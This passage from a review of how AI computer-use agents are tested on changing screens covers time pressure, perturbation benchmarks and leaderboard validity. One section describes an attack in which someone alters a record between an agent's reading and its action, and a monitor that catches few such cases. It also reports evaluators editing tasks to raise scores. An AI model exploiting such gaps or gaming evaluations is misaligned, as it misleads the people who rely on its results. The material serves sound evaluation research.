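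Better observation accounts for less of that gain than the paper's main comparison suggests. That comparison sets the whole system, at 22.1%, against an agent that gets one evenly sampled frame, at 16.8%. Choosing the frames carefully, without the system's other two parts, gave 17.4%, only about one task more than the sampled frame. Much of the rest of the gain came from the commenting model, GPT-5.4-mini. When Qwen3-VL-8B also did the commenting, the score was 11.3%, lower than with no additions.

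Li and Shi obtained much larger gains with a similar idea. Their software samples the screen about three times a second while the agent is thinking or acting, and keeps a frame only if at least 1% of the pixels have changed. It also transcribes any speech. At each step, the model writes a short description of what is new. This description stays in the model's record after the software discards the images.

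In one task, five customer reviews rotate every few seconds, and the agent must count how many contain the word "excellent." It can't get the answer from a single screenshot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down what each review said as it appeared, combined its notes with the extra frames, and gave the correct answer, two, on its third step.

Li and Shi tested eight models on 100 browser tasks of this kind, and the software raised every model's score without retraining. The gains ranged from 9 to 48 percentage points in the chart of main results, though the abstract gives the lower end as 17. How the software chose frames made almost no difference, which fits the DynamicGUIBench result. Most of the benefit appeared only once the model had turned the frames into text. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the extra images lowered performance, apparently because they diluted its attention to the rest of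 the input.

The size of these gains depends on the choice of tasks. Li and Shi designed all 100 tasks to be impossible to complete from ordinary screenshots, and four of the ten task types involve sound, which the unaided agents couldn't hear. The results show that agents can use this information when they get it, but they don't measure how often ordinary office work requires it.

Better observation also takes time. Li and Shi report that in browser games, the extra processing at each step can outweigh the benefit, and they recommend their software for work at a human pace. An agent that sees every frame of a drifting pop-up still misses the button if it takes too long to decide where to click.

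### Does longer reasoning hurt?

Models that reason at length before they answer usually do better on untimed tests. But if the environment changes while they reason, the extra time could make their answers too late.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. The benchmark imitates a smartphone with 12 apps, such as email, a calendar and a taxi service. Agents operate the apps through software commands instead of screenshots, so the results concern time spent thinking, not time spent clicking. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates its answer, and messages and other events arrive on schedule whether or not the model has finished.

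Some tasks have deadlines. In one, the agent must message the colleagues its user is meeting that day to ask who will order the taxi, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Froger et al. ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows its success rate on ordinary sequences of actions, on tasks that require adapting to new events, and on tasks with deadlines.

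| Reasoning effort | Ordinary actions | Adapting to new events | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5's score more than doubled on ordinary actions and doubled on adapting to new events, but fell to zero on deadlines. So a changing environment isn't by itself a reason for an agent to think less. For example, when someone replies with a different time for a meeting, careful thought helps as long as the agent has time for it.

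The deadline scores are all so low that the drop from 5.2% to zero is weak evidence by itself. Froger and colleagues therefore repeated these tasks without counting the time the model spent generating text. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Someone who used a test that ignored generation time to choose a model for these deadline tasks would therefore have picked GPT-5, the worse of the two.

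Reasoning doesn't always make an agent slower overall. The version of Claude 4 Sonnet that reasons at length wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, and it scored 8.5% on the deadline tasks, about the same as the ordinary version.

### A game that moves every six minutes

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, directly varied the time pressure in three simple games they built: crossing a busy road, steering a snake toward food, and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments a model produces one after another, so that the results wouldn't depend on computer speed. The game advances after a fixed number of tokens, and the agent makes a default move if it hasn't chosen one by then.

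One study compared three agents built on DeepSeek's models. The planning agent reasons without a time limit and then carries out a series of moves. The reactive agent must answer before each update. The third agent, AgileThinker, runs both processes at once and lets the reactive process read the planner's unfinished reasoning.

When the time between updates was cut from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 out of 1 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. In one game of Snake, the planner was still reasoning about an old position while the snake moved on, and its plan ran the snake into a wall. Speed alone wasn't enough either, since the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

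When Wen and colleagues forced the reasoning model to stop at the limit, it scored only 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model that doesn't reason at length. Its unfinished reasoning often produced no usable move.

They also ran the games against a real clock, with an update every six minutes. The planning agent scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00 on the three games. A faster model would need less time to decide, but the result shows that even an environment that updates this slowly can change too fast for an agent.

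### Can an agent learn when to stop thinking?

These results could mean that long reasoning is unsuited to changing environments, or that training has never rewarded models for responding quickly. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, provide good evidence for the second explanation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Frogger (another road-crossing game) and Snake that either paused until the model moved or kept running while it reasoned.

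The table shows results from a Frogger task that none of the models had been trained on. The frog has to cross the road and return to its starting square. The game advances every 400 tokens under light time pressure and every 50 under heavy pressure.

| Training | Won, light pressure | Won, heavy pressure | Acted too late, heavy pressure | Made a wrong move, heavy pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
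| Game waits | 49.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 97.2% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Game runs, pressure increases gradually | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on a game that paused while it thought never made a wrong move, but under heavy time pressure a car hit it every time while it was still thinking. A second model, with a fixed limit on its reasoning, moved on time but often wrongly. The third model learned to think longer when it had time and to act quickly when it didn't. It also received each new view of the board while reasoning, so it could revise its choice before moving.

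Across the tasks used in training, models that learned to reason against a running clock also beat a model that learned to act without reasoning, so reasoning helped even under time pressure. The failure came from training in environments that pause while the agent thinks, which is how developers train most computer-use agents.

How far this applies to office software is uncertain. The study used one small model in two grid-based games, and its training method requires control over how fast the environment changes. A developer can slow down a simulated website but not a real one.

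### Checking again just before acting

An agent can also protect itself by checking that what it read earlier is still true. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks for agents that use software commands for banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. They found 56 in which the agent reads something and later acts as if it were still true. Their main concern is an attacker who changes a file or message between the reading and the action. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, later work found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

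Lilienthal and Hong tried three defenses with GPT-4o:

- They rewrote the user's request so that, where possible, it told the agent to confirm the current state immediately before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- They had a monitor watch for risky pairs of commands. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's model solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
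- They combined the check and the action into a single command. This cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

The experiment couldn't really measure the benefit of rechecking, even though the first result looks like a failure of rechecking. The researchers counted plans in which an action relies on an earlier reading, and that includes plans with a last-second check. A fresh check shortens the gap between the reading and the action, which the count doesn't measure. The researchers also didn't change any records during the runs, so the study doesn't show how many wrong actions a recheck would have prevented.

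With all three defenses combined, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to about five. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 original plans were vulnerable. A monitor that catches 14% of those 55 would flag about eight, so the 12% may count only the cases the monitor detected.

Combining the two commands is the most convincing of the three defenses. It removes the model's thinking time between the check and the action, which cuts the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. When changes are rare, 1 − e^(−rd) is nearly equal to rd, so a change during the shorter gap is about 24 times less likely.

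An agent that works from screenshots can't get the same benefit by looking again, because it then has to think about the new screenshot before it clicks. Rechecking can shorten a gap of several minutes, such as the one between reading a spending limit and approving a claim, but only to the length of one cycle. For a moving button, the check would have to be a small program that, just before the click, compares the area around the target with the screenshot and cancels the click if they differ. Li and Shi's software already compares frames in under a millisecond, but only to decide what to show the model.

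### Several actions from one look

Agents can also save time by planning several actions from one screenshot. To enter a formula in a spreadsheet, an agent might click a cell, type the formula and fill the column without taking another screenshot. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand how much such grouping could shorten tasks on OSWorld. For the spreadsheet program, it cut the average task from 13.6 steps to 5.9. For the email program, where actions more often open new windows, the average fell only from 9.6 to 8.8.

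On OSWorld 2.0, grouping reduced the number of turns (cycles of looking, thinking and acting) by about half.

| Model | Actions per turn | Turns per task | Actions per task | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 190.5 | 190.5 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 103 | 481.8 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 318.4 | 318.4 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 160.7 | 597.1 | 18.2% |

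Both models completed slightly more tasks with grouping, about two more for Opus 4.8 and five more for Opus 4.7. They also took far more actions, averaging about four or five per look. Most of the benchmark's tasks don't change during a run, so these scores are weak evidence about the risk of looking less often.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs five actions, each taking one second, and thinks for 20 seconds after every screenshot. Something that affects its work changes every ten minutes on average. If the agent takes a new screenshot before each action, it spends 100 seconds thinking, and there is a 15% chance that at least one action is based on an outdated screenshot. If it plans all five actions from one screenshot, and this takes no longer than planning one, the last action starts 24 seconds after the screenshot, and the chance falls to 4%.

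When a change occurs, though, the agent that plans all five actions at once usually takes most or all of them on the wrong screen. The agent that checks the screen before each action usually makes only one mistake before it sees the change. The expected number of misplaced actions is almost the same, at 0.18 with grouping and 0.16 without, because grouping makes these failures less frequent but more severe.

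Whether an agent should group its actions or look again before each one depends on what the actions do. Five keystrokes in the wrong cell are easy to undo, so grouping makes sense for filling in a spreadsheet that nobody else is editing. If the fifth action sends a payment, looking again first is worth another 20 seconds.

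## Do agents with higher static scores also do better when things change?

A static score usually overstates how often an agent will succeed once pop-ups appear, records change or a deadline approaches. Someone choosing between two agents may not mind, as long as the agent with the higher static score still does better under such changes. To check this, researchers need scores for several agents on the same tasks, with and without the changes.

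### Ten websites with six kinds of trouble

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with eight models in *StressWeb*. They wrote 149 tasks and had an AI agent build ten websites around them, including a shop, a calendar, an email service and a ride-hailing service. People then checked the sites. During each run, scripts inspect the page to see whether the model has passed several checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. The score is the percentage of checkpoints passed, so a model can earn credit on a task it doesn't finish.

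Each model attempted every task on the ordinary sites and on six altered versions, which makes 1,043 runs per model:

- Noisy page code: the code behind the page contains decoy elements and broken-up text.
- Altered layout: text changes size, and elements are rotated or out of place.
- Failed actions: each click or text entry has a 35% chance of doing nothing.
- Pop-ups: windows with varying messages interrupt the task.
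- Announced rule change: some buttons need a double click, and the page says so.
- Unannounced rule change: the same buttons need a double click, but nothing says so. A single click only selects the button.

Only the failed actions and the pop-ups happen partway through a run. The other four alterations are there from the start, so they test how an agent handles an unusual website rather than one that changes while the agent is using it. The double-click rule, for example, differs from what the agent has learned elsewhere but stays the same throughout the run.

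| Condition | Average score | Retention | Rank correlation with clean scores | Pairs of models that swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% | – | – | – |
| Noisy page code | 49.8% | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 of 28 |
| Failed actions | 46.1% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 2 of 28 |
| Altered layout | 45.8% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 3 of 28 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3 of 28 |
| Announced rule change | 31.3% | 0.58 | 0.79 | 5 of 28 |
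| Unannounced rule change | 26.2% | 0.49 | 0.73 | 5 of 28, and 1 tie |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions. They needed 7 steps on average on the clean sites and at most about 10 on the altered ones, so none of the alterations makes the tasks hard for people.

The models averaged between 49 and 80 steps on the clean sites and between 82 and 98 under the unannounced rule change. The limit was 100, so many of those later runs must have ended because the model ran out of steps. Many of the steps were repeats. In 96% of runs under the rule change, the model took exactly the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the clean sites, and one model took the same action 92 times in a row.

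### Working out a rank correlation

Bai and colleagues publish the scores but not the rank correlations, which come from a calculation on their main table. For pop-ups, it goes like this:

| Model | Clean score | Rank | Score with pop-ups | Rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 1 | 50.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 2 | 49.0% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 3 | 45.2% | 3 | 0 |
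| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 4 | 39.8% | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 5 | 42.3% | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7% | 6 | 40.9% | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7% | 7 | 38.0% | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 8 | 38.5% | 7 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. Spearman's formula for the rank correlation of n agents, where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks, is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

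With eight models this gives 1 − 48/504, or 0.90.

The correlations are based on only eight models, all of which newer models have since replaced. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.55 to 0.98 for the pop-up correlation of 0.90, and 0.05 to 0.95 for the unannounced rule change correlation of 0.73. The correlations fall steadily as the perturbations get more severe, which makes a real decline plausible, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.73 could be due to chance.

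Some of that decline also comes from near-ties. Under the unannounced rule change, four models scored between 23.4% and 25.4%, so their order means little. The announced rule change gives better evidence of a real reversal. GPT-5.2 scored half a point higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the clean sites, but with an on-page instruction to double-click, Opus 4.5 scored 39.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 29.0%.

### Good on order, poor on level

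StressWeb gives a different verdict on each of the three forecasts that a static score can support.

The clean score overestimates the success rate by 11 points on average with pop-ups and by 28 points with the unannounced rule change.

Clean scores predict the models' ranking much better. With pop-ups, 25 of the 28 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Bai and colleagues stress that clean rankings don't always carry over and that robustness is a separate ability, but much of the ranking does carry over in their data. The models' averages over their six perturbed scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 with their clean scores, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro still rank first and second.

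Clean scores did not predict retention, the share of its clean score that a model kept. The rank correlation between the two is −0.02 for pop-ups and 0.00 for the unannounced rule change. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest clean score but the highest retention in both conditions, 0.90 with pop-ups and 0.56 with the rule change. GPT-5.2 had the fourth-highest clean score and the lowest retention in both, 0.72 and 0.42. Luck lowers these correlations somewhat, because a lucky clean run raises a model's clean score and lowers the retention calculated from it.

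### Does the pattern hold in other studies?

Few studies that test agents on changing screens publish both clean and perturbed scores for many models. Two larger sets of results cover agents that work through software commands, and those tests corrupt information instead of changing the screen.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 model configurations on two multi-turn benchmarks, τ²-bench and VitaBench. Some models appear twice, with and without extended reasoning. In one condition, a language model made the user's requests vague, contradictory or rambling. In the other, it corrupted what the agent's tools returned, for example by making them fail, leave out data or report wrong facts. The scores average four attempts at each task, so they depend less on luck than most scores do.

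*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) tested ten newer models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers work across ordinary software applications. Each task has a clean version and 12 altered ones, which have missing, irrelevant or wrong information in the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the tool descriptions.

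The next table adds two studies discussed earlier. D-GARA interrupts agents on phones, and AgentHijack interrupts them on desktops. The rank correlations are again calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Perturbation | Models | Average clean score | Average perturbed score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, τ²-bench | User's requests | 25 | 64% | 56% | 0.96 |
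| Wang and colleagues, τ²-bench | Tool results | 25 | 64% | 42% | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues, VitaBench | User's requests | 25 | 41% | 33% | 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues, VitaBench | Tool results | 25 | 41% | 32% | 0.92 |
| Xu and colleagues, Toolathlon | Altered information | 10 | 25% | 18% | 0.98 |
| Xu and colleagues, APEX-Agents | Altered information | 10 | 70% | 55% | 0.65 |
| D-GARA | Dialogs and crashes | 5 | 66% | 48% | 0.87 |
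| AgentHijack | Nine disturbances | 7 | 13% | 9% | 1.00 |

The ranking of models mostly stays the same in these studies too. The perfect correlation for AgentHijack is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clean scores range from 4% to 24%, and few disturbances could reorder models that far apart. The 25 configurations in AgentNoiseBench are better evidence. Faulty tools lowered their τ²-bench scores by 22 points on average, but their ranking stayed mostly the same.

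APEX-Agents is the exception, mostly because of one model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score of the ten, 88.0%, but scored 47.0% on the altered tasks and fell to seventh. Among the other nine models, the rank correlation is 0.88. But a company that picked the model with the highest clean score would still have chosen DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost only five points and came first on the altered tasks.

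Xu and colleagues read 30 runs from both benchmarks in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the clean version. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and in none did it suggest that someone had altered the information. Most often, the model accepted a wrong value and carried it through to the final answer. A clean test gives an agent no reason to doubt what it reads, so the test can't show which agents check.

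Retention is less consistent across these studies than in StressWeb. The rank correlation between clean score and retention is −0.13 on APEX-Agents, 0.51 for faulty tools on τ²-bench and 0.77 on Toolathlon. Stronger agents therefore sometimes keep a larger share of their scores. The Toolathlon figure is uncertain, though, because each clean score there represents only about three to nine solved tasks.

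Models can rank very differently under time pressure. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score (42%) of the models that Froger and colleagues tested on Gaia2, but it failed every task with a deadline.

### Should leaderboards rank agents by how well their results transfer?

Most leaderboards rank agents by their average score on a fixed set of tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this average hides differences that matter in use, such as cost, speed and how an agent handles its tools, and that a ranking is only useful if it still holds on tasks outside the benchmark. The paper proposes to rank agents by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between rankings inside and outside the benchmark.

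They describe three tests of increasing severity, designed for AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment:

- Held-out tasks: split the benchmark at random and check whether the ranking on one part matches the ranking on the other. They consider this the weakest test, one that shows little if an agent ranking passes it and a lot if it fails.
- Another kind of equipment: rank agents on five of the benchmark's six subject areas and check the ranking on the sixth. A ranking based on chillers, for example, may not hold for hydraulic pumps.
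- Altered tasks: reword the request, rename a machine, shift the dates or add irrelevant details. An agent that understands the task should do equally well on both versions.

A rank correlation describes a group of agents, so it can't give any one agent a score. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest a formula for an agent c:

PV(c) = α × (average score) − β × (variation in its rank across the outside tests) − γ × (spread of its scores across tasks)

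The formula leaves the weights α, β and γ unspecified. It rewards good average results and penalizes variation in rank. This creates an odd incentive, because an agent that comes last in every outside test has no variation and avoids the penalty completely. An evaluator who has already run the outside tests could also rank the agents directly by those results. The correlation seems more useful than the formula, because an evaluator can use it to judge whether a cheap test can stand in for an expensive one when a new model comes out.

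Unusually for a position paper, theirs also specifies what would count against it. Patel and colleagues say that four things should turn out to be true in a proper experiment:

- The rank correlation between inside and outside results is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
- In at least 10% of random splits, agents from the top three inside the benchmark drop out of the top five outside it.
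- Agents with higher average scores tend to be less stable, with a correlation above 0.2.
- Ranking by their formula produces a noticeably different top ten from ranking by average score.

They promise to publish a refutation if these conditions fail, but they have not run the experiment. All their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, much of it from unpublished student projects, and none of it links a ranking to what happened after a company deployed an agent.

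The studies of perturbed tasks come closest to Patel and colleagues' third test and allow a rough check of the first condition. Of the 12 rank correlations from StressWeb, AgentNoiseBench and AgentPerturb, nine are above 0.85. The other three are for the two double-click rules and APEX-Agents. By Patel and colleagues' standard, concern about rankings is justified when an interface breaks a familiar rule or an agent has to notice bad information in professional work, but mostly unjustified for pop-ups and failed clicks.

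Switching to different tasks may change how agents rank more than perturbing the same tasks does. Patel and colleagues cite a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Most of the perturbations above changed the ranking less than that. A company may therefore learn more from a static test on tasks like its own than from a perturbed test on unrelated ones.

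### A competition with hidden tasks

The main evidence for the proposal comes from a competition that Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Teams could use their scores on 11 public tasks to improve their agents. The organizers then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about other types of equipment. All teams had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track, they could change the instructions for breaking a task into steps, and in the execution track, they could change the code that carried out the steps.

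Of 149 registered teams, 20 had results to compare in planning and 13 in execution.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the planning track, public scores predicted the teams' ranking fairly well but overstated their performance by 11 points. In the execution track, the average score was almost the same on both sets of tasks, but the public ranking did not predict the ranking on the other set. The leader on the public tasks fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams that scored 45.5% on the public tasks rose to 63.6%.

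The −0.13 correlation comes from 13 teams, which is far too few to prove that leaderboards don't work. The 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. The report on the competition comes close to claiming such proof when it concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance." *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges the uncertainty and calls the execution result suggestive only, although elsewhere it counts the same result as partial support for its first condition.

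The scores are also coarse. With 11 tasks, each one is worth about nine points, so the leader's drop amounts to three tasks. Thirteen teams had only five different public scores among them, so much of the ranking depended on ties. The organizers entered each team's best public submission out of as many as 50 attempts, which favors lucky submissions, and luck doesn't carry over to new tasks. The final standings also depended on the weights in the scoring formula. When the organizers tried 80 other combinations of weights, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

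Two features of the competition limit what we can conclude from it about changing environments. First, the hidden tasks were new, but nothing in them changed while an agent was working, so the results measure transfer to other tasks rather than the ability to cope with a pop-up or an altered record. Second, every team used the same model, which removed the differences in underlying ability that usually separate agents on a leaderboard. Public scores might have predicted hidden ones much better if some teams had used a far stronger model than others.

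### The case for general ability

That second limitation points to the best argument for static scores. An agent that reads a screen accurately, remembers its goal and notices when a click has failed will probably do well whether or not its environment changes, because both cases require the same abilities. Static tests also require some recovery. An agent that opens the wrong menu on OSWorld has to notice and close it, much as it would if someone else had opened the menu. If one general ability drives both results, any test that measures it well will rank agents roughly correctly for a changing environment, and nobody will have to build such an environment to compare them.

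A good static test is also cheap and easy to repeat. StressWeb needs seven runs per task instead of one. For the same money, an evaluator could run each clean task seven times and cut the error due to luck by a factor of about 2.6 (the square root of seven). AgentPerturb needs 13 runs per task, and Xu and colleagues had the computing budget to finish the full set for only 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks.

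*PACE* (2026) takes the argument further and proposes to predict agents' scores from tests in which a model just answers questions. It argues that the two kinds of test draw on overlapping abilities, while tests of agents need special environments and are sensitive to outside disturbances. But these two kinds of test differ more than a clean task differs from the same task with pop-ups.

There is good evidence of a general ability, in the sense that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 12 benchmarks covering academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and professional work. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

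Zhu also found that one dimension doesn't capture everything. For each of the four benchmarks of professional work, he predicted the scores from results on the other 11 benchmarks. With the simple linear methods that fit best, three dimensions predicted the missing scores better than one. The improvement was real but small, at 0.037 in squared error on a scale where the scores have a variance of about 1, and it reversed under another family of methods. A model's release date also explains about half of the variation in the main dimension, so a high correlation between two benchmarks may partly reflect newer models being better at most things.

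*APTBench* (2025) found the opposite of what the general-ability argument predicts. Models' scores on well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs mostly had weak correlations with their scores on agent benchmarks, and many of the correlations were negative. One possible reason is that the models all did fairly well on the general tests, which would leave too little variation in their scores to show a strong correlation. Zhu's analysis deserves more weight because it covers far more recent models and tests.

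### Does general ability carry over to robustness?

None of this shows that general ability protects an agent when its information is wrong or its environment changes. Xu and colleagues tested that more directly by comparing how much of its score each model kept with its result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many general tests. More capable models tended to keep more of their scores, and the three most capable lost, on average, less than half the share that the others lost. But the relationship was weak and not statistically significant with ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, yet on APEX-Agents Pro lost 4% of its clean score and Flash lost 47%.

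A model's score on the clean version of a task seems to predict its score on the altered version better than its general reputation does. A calculation from the same data gives the general index a rank correlation with scores on the altered tasks of about 0.40 on APEX-Agents and 0.53 on Toolathlon. Scores on the clean versions of those tasks correlate more strongly, at 0.65 and 0.98. StressWeb has a similar example, in which o4-mini beat GPT-5.2, a much newer model, in all seven conditions.

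Extended reasoning, one of the main sources of recent progress, doesn't clearly make agents more robust. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that models which reason at length sometimes invent explanations for corrupted data instead of discarding it. They also say these models were less robust in most scenarios, but their main results are more mixed. When tools returned bad results, the reasoning models kept 69% of their average clean score on τ²-bench, compared with 62% for the other models. On VitaBench, they kept 80%, compared with 74%. They kept less only on search tasks, at 78% compared with 82%.

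An agent's robustness may also depend on the software around its model. *RealGUINoise* tests two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, that both run on GPT-5.5. Each solved 40.0% of the 35 clean phone tasks. With disturbances such as incoming calls and overlays, Mobile-Agent-E solved 25.7% and AppAgent 8.6%. These are pass@3 scores, and the gap is only six tasks, so the measurement is imprecise. Still, neither the model nor the clean score could have predicted which agent would cope better, because both were the same. The difference must come from the surrounding software, such as how it presents the screen and recovers from mistakes, or from luck.

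### Why close rivals are hard to separate

A simple model shows how general ability can matter a great deal and still fail to settle the choice between two leading agents. Suppose an agent's clean score is g, and that its score in a changing environment is

g − c + r

Here c is the average loss that all agents suffer, and r is how much better or worse than average this agent copes. Suppose also that r is unrelated to g. The loss c lowers every score equally, so it makes the clean score a bad forecast of the success rate without affecting the order. The correlation between the two scores depends only on how widely g and r vary among the agents:

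correlation = sd(g) / √(sd(g)² + sd(r)²)

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

In StressWeb, the standard deviation is about 6 points for clean scores and about 3 points for losses to pop-ups. The formula gives a correlation of 6/√45, or 0.89, close to the rank correlation of 0.90 in the data. If an evaluator compares only leading agents, whose clean scores might have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation falls to 2/√13, or 0.55, even though the agents cope with pop-ups exactly as before.

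The results for StressWeb's middle group, four models with clean scores between 52.7% and 57.5%, are close to what the formula suggests. The rank correlation between their clean scores and their scores under each change is 0.4 for pop-ups and 0 for the unannounced rule change. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but their clean scores are about as close together as those of the leaders on OSWorld-Verified.

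The formula also explains why static scores look like good predictors when the disturbances are mild. On OSWorld-Noisy, the disturbances lower a small model's score by only two or three points, so r can't vary much, and the ranking of agents without disturbances would be hard to change.

If a company is choosing between agents that score within a few points of each other on unperturbed tasks, it would therefore do better to spend its testing budget on perturbed versions of its own tasks.

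## How can a test change during a run and still be repeatable?

A company that wants to test agents on perturbed versions of its own tasks has to decide where the changes will come from. Live websites change on their own, so two agents tested on different days may face different tasks. If the evaluator scripts every change, both agents can face the same test, but the changes are only as realistic as the evaluator makes them.

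### How quickly do tests on live websites go out of date?

Even OSWorld, which relies on live websites for only a small share of its tasks, needed a lot of upkeep. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Many of these were ambiguous instructions or graders that rejected correct work, but others arose because websites had changed since the benchmark's release 15 months earlier. Some booking tasks had expired, Speedtest.net had dropped the data export that one task required, and Budget.com had started to show CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

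XLANG Lab mostly repaired the graders and left the tasks unchanged, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. Where that wasn't enough, it changed the task, for example by replacing the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek. It also found that evaluators had been running their own modified copies of the benchmark and had sometimes altered tasks to raise the score.

Benchmarks that consist entirely of live websites age faster. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, the set of recorded demonstrations from 2023, and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated recorded solution. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier project in which 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. At that rate, about 23% would expire in two years, so the 47% probably includes many tasks that could still be completed by a different route.

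Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The best of six agents, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of them, although developers had reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager, an older live-web benchmark. WebVoyager's tasks were much easier, so the gap should not be blamed on changing websites. A crude agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

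Xue and colleagues promise to replace outdated tasks with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable but makes scores from different dates harder to compare. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), published six months later, the best of 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web reached only 42.3%. Those evaluations tested agents other than Operator, and the websites could have changed in the meantime, so we can't tell from this score and Operator's whether agents got better or worse.

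Developers also disagree about which tasks to leave out. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) compares four published WebVoyager scores between 82% and 87%. One developer had removed eight of the 643 tasks as invalid, another had removed three, and the other two didn't say how many they removed. Putting the eight tasks back would lower the first developer's score by at most one point, from 85.8% to 84.8%, even if its agent failed all eight. That is a fifth of the range between the four scores. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for the two developers that gave no number.

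Tasks on the live web still become unusable. *WebFovea* (2026) tested its agent on 100 live-web tasks. The website was unreachable in 16 of them, and in 13 the stored answer was outdated or used a different definition. The agent answered about 55 correctly in at least one run. If the two groups of unusable tasks don't overlap, that is about 55 of the 71 usable tasks, or 77%.

Live-web benchmarks can reduce the problems caused by changing pages. *CAP* (2026), a live-web benchmark with 420 tasks, writes and tests each task within about a week, avoids facts that change often, and advises evaluators to publish the date of each test. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot as evidence for every reference answer.

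Live websites are still not a good test of change during a run, because they make the test less repeatable and provide few of the changes it needs. Ishmam and Marino point out that meaningful changes to websites usually unfold over long periods. If a site is redesigned twice a year, the chance of a redesign during a given ten-minute run is about 1 in 26,000. Prices and stock change more often, but the evaluator can't choose when.

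### Where controlled changes come from

Evaluators who want changes on demand have to produce them. The table compares live websites with the main alternatives.

| Source of change | What sets it off | What all agents share | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live website (Online-Mind2Web) | The site's owners and visitors | The wording of the task | Repeatability |
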